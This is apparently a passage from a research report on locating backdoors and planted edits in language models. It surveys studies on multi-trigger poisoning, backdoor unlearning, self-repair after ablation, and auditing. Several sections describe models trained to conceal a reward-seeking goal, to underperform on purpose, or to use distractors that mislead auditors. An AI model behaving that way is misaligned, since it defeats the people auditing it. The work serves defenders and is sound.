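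Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as editing all the heads. They also tried editing 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits were as effective as editing all the heads, although the probes had not rated any of those five heads highly. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads came from the weaker editing method. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the behavior is located where the edit was made.

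In Fan and colleagues' other sessions, the 27-billion-weight model also edited its own undamaged weights to stop long answers from running out of tokens. In one session, it changed only layer 63 and solved 4.0 percentage points more of the new problems. In another, it started again from the original weights, changed one setting in all 48 linear-attention layers and gained 6.6 points. Both edits reduced the same failure, so neither edit's success shows where the failure comes from.

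The company with the altered coding model could make this mistake. Suppose an auditor finds an edit to layer 12 that stops the redirect. The company then has a repair, but the contractor's change may be in layer 5, and the new edit may only block its effect. If the company has the original model, it can get better evidence of the change's location by restoring one layer at a time, because this undoes only what the contractor changed.

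An auditor who doesn't have the original weights needs evidence besides a successful repair. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the weights in layer 30 looked abnormal before the model repaired them, and changing 19 other matrices had almost no effect. An auditor could look for both signs in a real case, but could not confirm the answer as the researchers did, because the researchers had put the damage there themselves.

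## Several interacting changes in real networks

Fan and colleagues damaged one block of one matrix, and Youssef and colleagues traced edits one at a time, but a contractor's fine-tune may change dozens of behaviors at once. Diagnosis theory shows that several faults can mask one another or produce the same symptoms. Only experiments can show how often this happens in trained networks, because their parts depend on each other in ways that nobody designed.

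### Fifty-two behaviors with one aim

The reward-model sycophant is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers trained to get high scores from the reward models that score answers during training. It learned dozens of behaviors that reward models supposedly score highly, and further training taught it to conceal their purpose. Shenoy and colleagues attached their introspection adapter to this model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of 52 behaviors, compared with 2 without the adapter. Nobody had directly trained one of the 16, so the model must have generalized from the others. No answer mentioned that all the behaviors were meant to get high scores.

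The 36 missing behaviors don't prove that the behaviors interfered with one another, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to report only one behavior per model and had no models with just one of the 52 for comparison. The result does show that a defender can get a correct list of symptoms without learning their common cause. Diff Mining, which gave Kocher and colleagues tokens for separate habits of this kind, has a similar limit.

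An attacker can also add harmless oddities, or distractors, to draw attention away from a harmful behavior. Shenoy and colleagues tested two deliberately underperforming models from an earlier auditing game, in which ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. One model underperforms in general, while the other underperforms only in computer-security exercises and also has distractors. The adapter reported underperformance about twice as often for these models as for others, so one report only about doubles the odds that a model is deliberately underperforming. Because the rate combines both models, it doesn't show how well the distractors worked.

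### Several backdoors in one model

A model can contain several backdoors without them weakening each other. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three open models with 2 to 3 billion weights to mislabel any text that contains a name such as "James Bond". Each trigger appeared in 150 poisoned examples. Each trigger's success rate differed by at most two percentage points between models that learned one trigger and models that learned three.

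Similar triggers can strengthen each other. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B gave the wrong label after training on "James Bond" alone or with other triggers. Similar triggers, such as "Jim Bar", have token vectors close to those of "James Bond".

| Text contains | "James Bond" alone | With similar triggers | With dissimilar triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 87% | 88% | 88% |
| Only "James" | 43% | 71% | 43% |
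| One word between "James" and "Bond" | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Twenty words between them | 44% | 86% | 46% |

Adding triggers also adds poisoned examples, but adding dissimilar triggers had almost no effect, so the similarity must matter. This interaction could help a defender, because a backdoor that responds to many variations of its trigger is easier to find by guessing.

The researchers also compared the weights of a clean model with those of a model that had learned several similar triggers. The embedding matrix, which holds the initial vector for every token, had changed the most. They then reset different parts of the poisoned model to their values from before fine-tuning, retrained those parts on clean data, and tested the triggers again.

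| Part reset and retrained | Success rate of the triggers |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Embedding matrix | 87% |
| MLPs in layers 7 to 27 | 49% |
| MLPs in layers 0 to 20 | 34% |
| All MLPs | 27% |
| Whole model | 23% |

A name that was never a trigger led to the wrong label about 20 percent of the time. Against that baseline, retraining the whole model removed nearly all of the trigger's effect. The part that changed most, the embedding matrix, was a poor guide to the cause. It may have changed most because it is by far the largest matrix, with 12 percent of the model's weights. The MLPs clearly mattered more, but the results don't narrow down the location much further. The two ranges of layers overlap, and retraining weights that never stored a trigger can still suppress it.

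Removing one backdoor can disable others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier et al., 2026) studied six models with eight backdoors each, each triggered by a different sequence of three rare words. Two backdoors switched the text to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two changed it to uppercase or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on texts that contained its trigger but continued normally.

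In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one, while removing the Bob-sentence backdoor left it almost intact. The fixed-sentence backdoors nearly always kept working after other backdoors were removed. Training on text without triggers had no such effect. In Gaperon 8B, whose developers had planted French and German backdoors during its original training, removing either one disabled the other.

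Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore any three rare words in a row. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that one removal disables another backdoor when both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this for the French backdoor, they ran the model on text with the French trigger and measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP. If r is the change after removing the French backdoor itself and s is the change after removing a different one, the distance between the two removals is

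D = Σ_c |s_c − r_c|,

where c runs over all the heads and MLPs. They repeated this for each backdoor. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation between this distance and the success rate that remained averaged 0.93. Part of that correlation would appear whatever the cause. Once the French trigger stops working, the model continues in English, just as it does after a direct removal, so its activations should look similar too.

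If the contractor had planted a second backdoor besides the redirect, training against the Beech sentence might disable both, and the company would never learn about the second. Or the training might leave the second working, and the successful repair would falsely reassure the company.

### Behaviors that share parts

A planted behavior can share components with a model's normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads that respond to language-switching triggers with those the model normally uses to set its output language. Their Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one, is between 0.18 and 0.43. If two lists of ten heads share five, for example, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Removing the shared heads might stop the backdoor but could also damage the model's ordinary use of languages.

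Different backdoors can also share parts. When Mahmoud and colleagues amplified one of the five shared features on prompts without a trigger, the backdoor that misjudges a text's tone activated in 89 percent of cases, and the one that gives unsafe advice about a country activated in 78 percent. A defender who finds this feature unusually active has evidence of a backdoor but can't tell from it which one. The two backdoors were in separate models, so the study doesn't show how they would interact in one model.

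### Edits that interfere

Edits to single facts can interfere because each edit affects more than its own fact. Two ROME edits to the same MLP output matrix give

W_new = W_old + u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ.

Let k be the MLP's activations for a prompt about the first fact. The edits then add

u₁(v₁·k) + u₂(v₂·k)

to the residual stream. The first term is the intended change, and the second is interference from the other edit. Suppose v₁·k is 1 and v₂·k is 0.1, so a tenth of the second edit leaks into the first fact. One such leak may do no harm. But with 100 other edits like the second, each writing a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the leaks would typically add up to a vector of length √100 × 0.1 = 1. That is as large as the intended change if u₁ also has length 1.

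Subtracting the original matrix gives the sum of the two edits exactly, but the sum doesn't determine the edits. It also equals

(u₁ + u₂)v₁ᵀ + u₂(v₂ − v₁)ᵀ,

which describes two different edits with the same combined effect. Singular value decomposition chooses terms that are perpendicular to one another, and the attacker's edits need not be. If the edits are in different matrices, however, subtraction separates them.

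### Later layers that compensate

The rest of a network can also compensate for a change, hiding much of its effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested a 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, disabling one layer's attention at a time by replacing its output with the output from an unrelated prompt. In many cases, attention in a later layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

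Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. They calculate it as

repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair varied so much between heads, and even between words for the same head, that Rushing and Nanda reject any fixed rule such as 70 percent repair. Disabling a head sometimes raised the score. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of the repair to normalization, which rescales the residual stream and can amplify the other contributions when one is missing.

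*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-studied case in the small model GPT-2. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". On prompts like this, the model scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the other name. Disabling the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling all 11 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so a defender who tested the heads one at a time would predict only about half the damage.

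To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measure each head's importance twice:

score(u) = E(u, main heads disabled) − E(u, model intact),

where E is the size of the change in the model's output when head u is disabled. A backup has a high score because it becomes important only when the main heads are missing. These scores separated the eight backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for disabling single heads in the intact model.

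The method needs only two tests per head, but the investigator must already know the three main heads. With 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage when disabled, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The model's 144 heads allow 487,344 sets of three, so trying every set would undo most of the reduction in testing.

These results might suggest that backups switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the links responsible are active all the time. They had four models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of these neurons' signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. They then measured how much later components supported the correct verdict. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution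 followed a line,

contribution = a + gλ.

Suppose a is 0 and g is −2. The component normally lowers the correct verdict's score by 2 points. When the signal disappears, so does this reduction, and the score falls less than expected. The component seems to have repaired the damage, although the rule relating its output to the signal hasn't changed. Of the 68 components, 52 had a negative g.

An investigator can partly predict the size of g from the stored weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73. That could help a defender distinguish a reaction from a change, but so far the evidence covers only true-or-false judgments and components selected because they write words related to truth. The study also found a direct interaction in the models with two main neurons, where slightly weakening both neurons moved the later components more than the sum of their separate effects.

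Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote, even when nothing is disabled. The cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averages about −0.2, where −1 would mean exact opposites. The effect depends on direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer often either cancels a direction almost completely or strengthens it by about half. An edit that adds 1 unit to the residual stream may therefore leave roughly 0 or 1.5 units one layer later. An investigator who looks only at later activations could miss one edit and overestimate another of the same size.

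All these experiments changed activations in models with unaltered weights. A layer responds to the values in the residual stream regardless of what produced them, so it should respond the same way if a damaged matrix writes those values. This is less certain after fine-tuning, which may have changed the later layers too.

### Different weights, same behavior

Even a complete record of a model's outputs may not show where a change is. A standard attention head multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, and only their product affects the result. Doubling either matrix doubles the head's contribution, so no test of the outputs can show which one somebody doubled. If somebody doubles one and halves the other, the changes cancel and the outputs stay the same.

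Research on faulty deep-learning programs offers an analogy. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated four tools that look for mistakes in how a network is built or trained, such as a poor learning rate. When only one known fix per program counted as correct, the best tool found 31 percent of the faults on average. The researchers then searched for other changes that work at least as well, training each candidate ten times because results vary between runs. When these alternatives also counted, the best average rose to 61 percent.

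This is only an analogy, because the faults were in the training programs and fixing them required retraining the networks. The tools could also succeed in several ways, since any change that makes the network train well is a good fix. The question of which weights the company's contractor altered has only one correct answer, even if many repairs would work. A test of defenders should therefore score repair and localization separately.

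### How much interaction limits localization

The claim that interacting changes prevent localization is most convincing when a defender has only the model's behavior or its self-reports. Different weights can then produce exactly the same evidence, and testing one part at a time can miss any part whose function another part can take over. Even an accurate self-report describes a behavior without showing where in the model it arises.

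A defender who has the altered file but not the original can find the edits more easily if they leave visible marks. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of a matrix's largest weight to its median weight exposed the damage. That ratio depends only on the matrix being checked, so damage elsewhere can't hide a fault there. Two equally conspicuous faults would be as easy to find this way as one.

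The claim is much weaker when the original model is available for comparison. Subtracting its weights from the current ones reveals every altered value. Compensation can't hide any of these changes or add false ones, because a layer that only responds to a change elsewhere keeps its old weights.

The remaining problem is working out which altered values cause which behavior. For a few direct edits, the company can restore values with the search procedure from "The theory of diagnosing several faults at once", which assumes that no change suppresses the redirect. Ahmad and colleagues found many counteracting links, which makes this assumption doubtful. If some of the contractor's permitted training weakens the redirect, restoring those weights would strengthen it.

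A partly restored model also combines layers that never trained together, so the redirect might stop only because the model can no longer write working code. The company should therefore test the model on ordinary coding tasks after every step. After a full fine-tune, the company would have to decide how to group millions of altered values before restoring any group.

### Varying the number of changes

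No published study appears to have planted a controlled number of interacting changes in a language model and measured how much worse localization gets as the number grows. Bouger and colleagues always used eight backdoors. Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared one trigger with three, but they measured how well the triggers worked, not how well a defender could locate them.

The models that Shenoy and colleagues made to train their adapter come close to a suitable test set. Some have a harmful behavior and one distractor, and others have a harmful behavior and two distractors. The harmful behavior makes up 25 percent of the training examples in both groups. But the groups have different harmful behaviors, and the share of distractor examples is twice as large in the second group.

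A better test would use direct edits, because a full fine-tune alters too many weights for anyone to know the correct answer. Researchers could plant one, two, four or eight edits in copies of the same model. In some copies, each edit would cause its own behavior. In others, either of two edits would be enough to cause a behavior, or the behavior would require both. With eight edits, switching each one on or off gives 256 versions of the model. The researchers could then measure every interaction directly. For two edits a and b, it is

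effect of both − effect of a − effect of b.

Each edit should be about the same size, and each test model would need a control with the same number of harmless edits. Otherwise, a detector could do well by measuring only the total amount of change. Some investigators would see only the model's outputs or self-reports, others only the altered file, and others both the original and altered files. The researchers would count how many edited matrices each investigator finds, how many unedited ones it wrongly flags, and how often it links an edit to the right behavior. If the theory carries over to trained networks, investigators with only outputs should do worse as the number of edits grows, especially where one edit can replace another. Those with both files should still find every edited matrix and make mistakes only in linking edits to behaviors.
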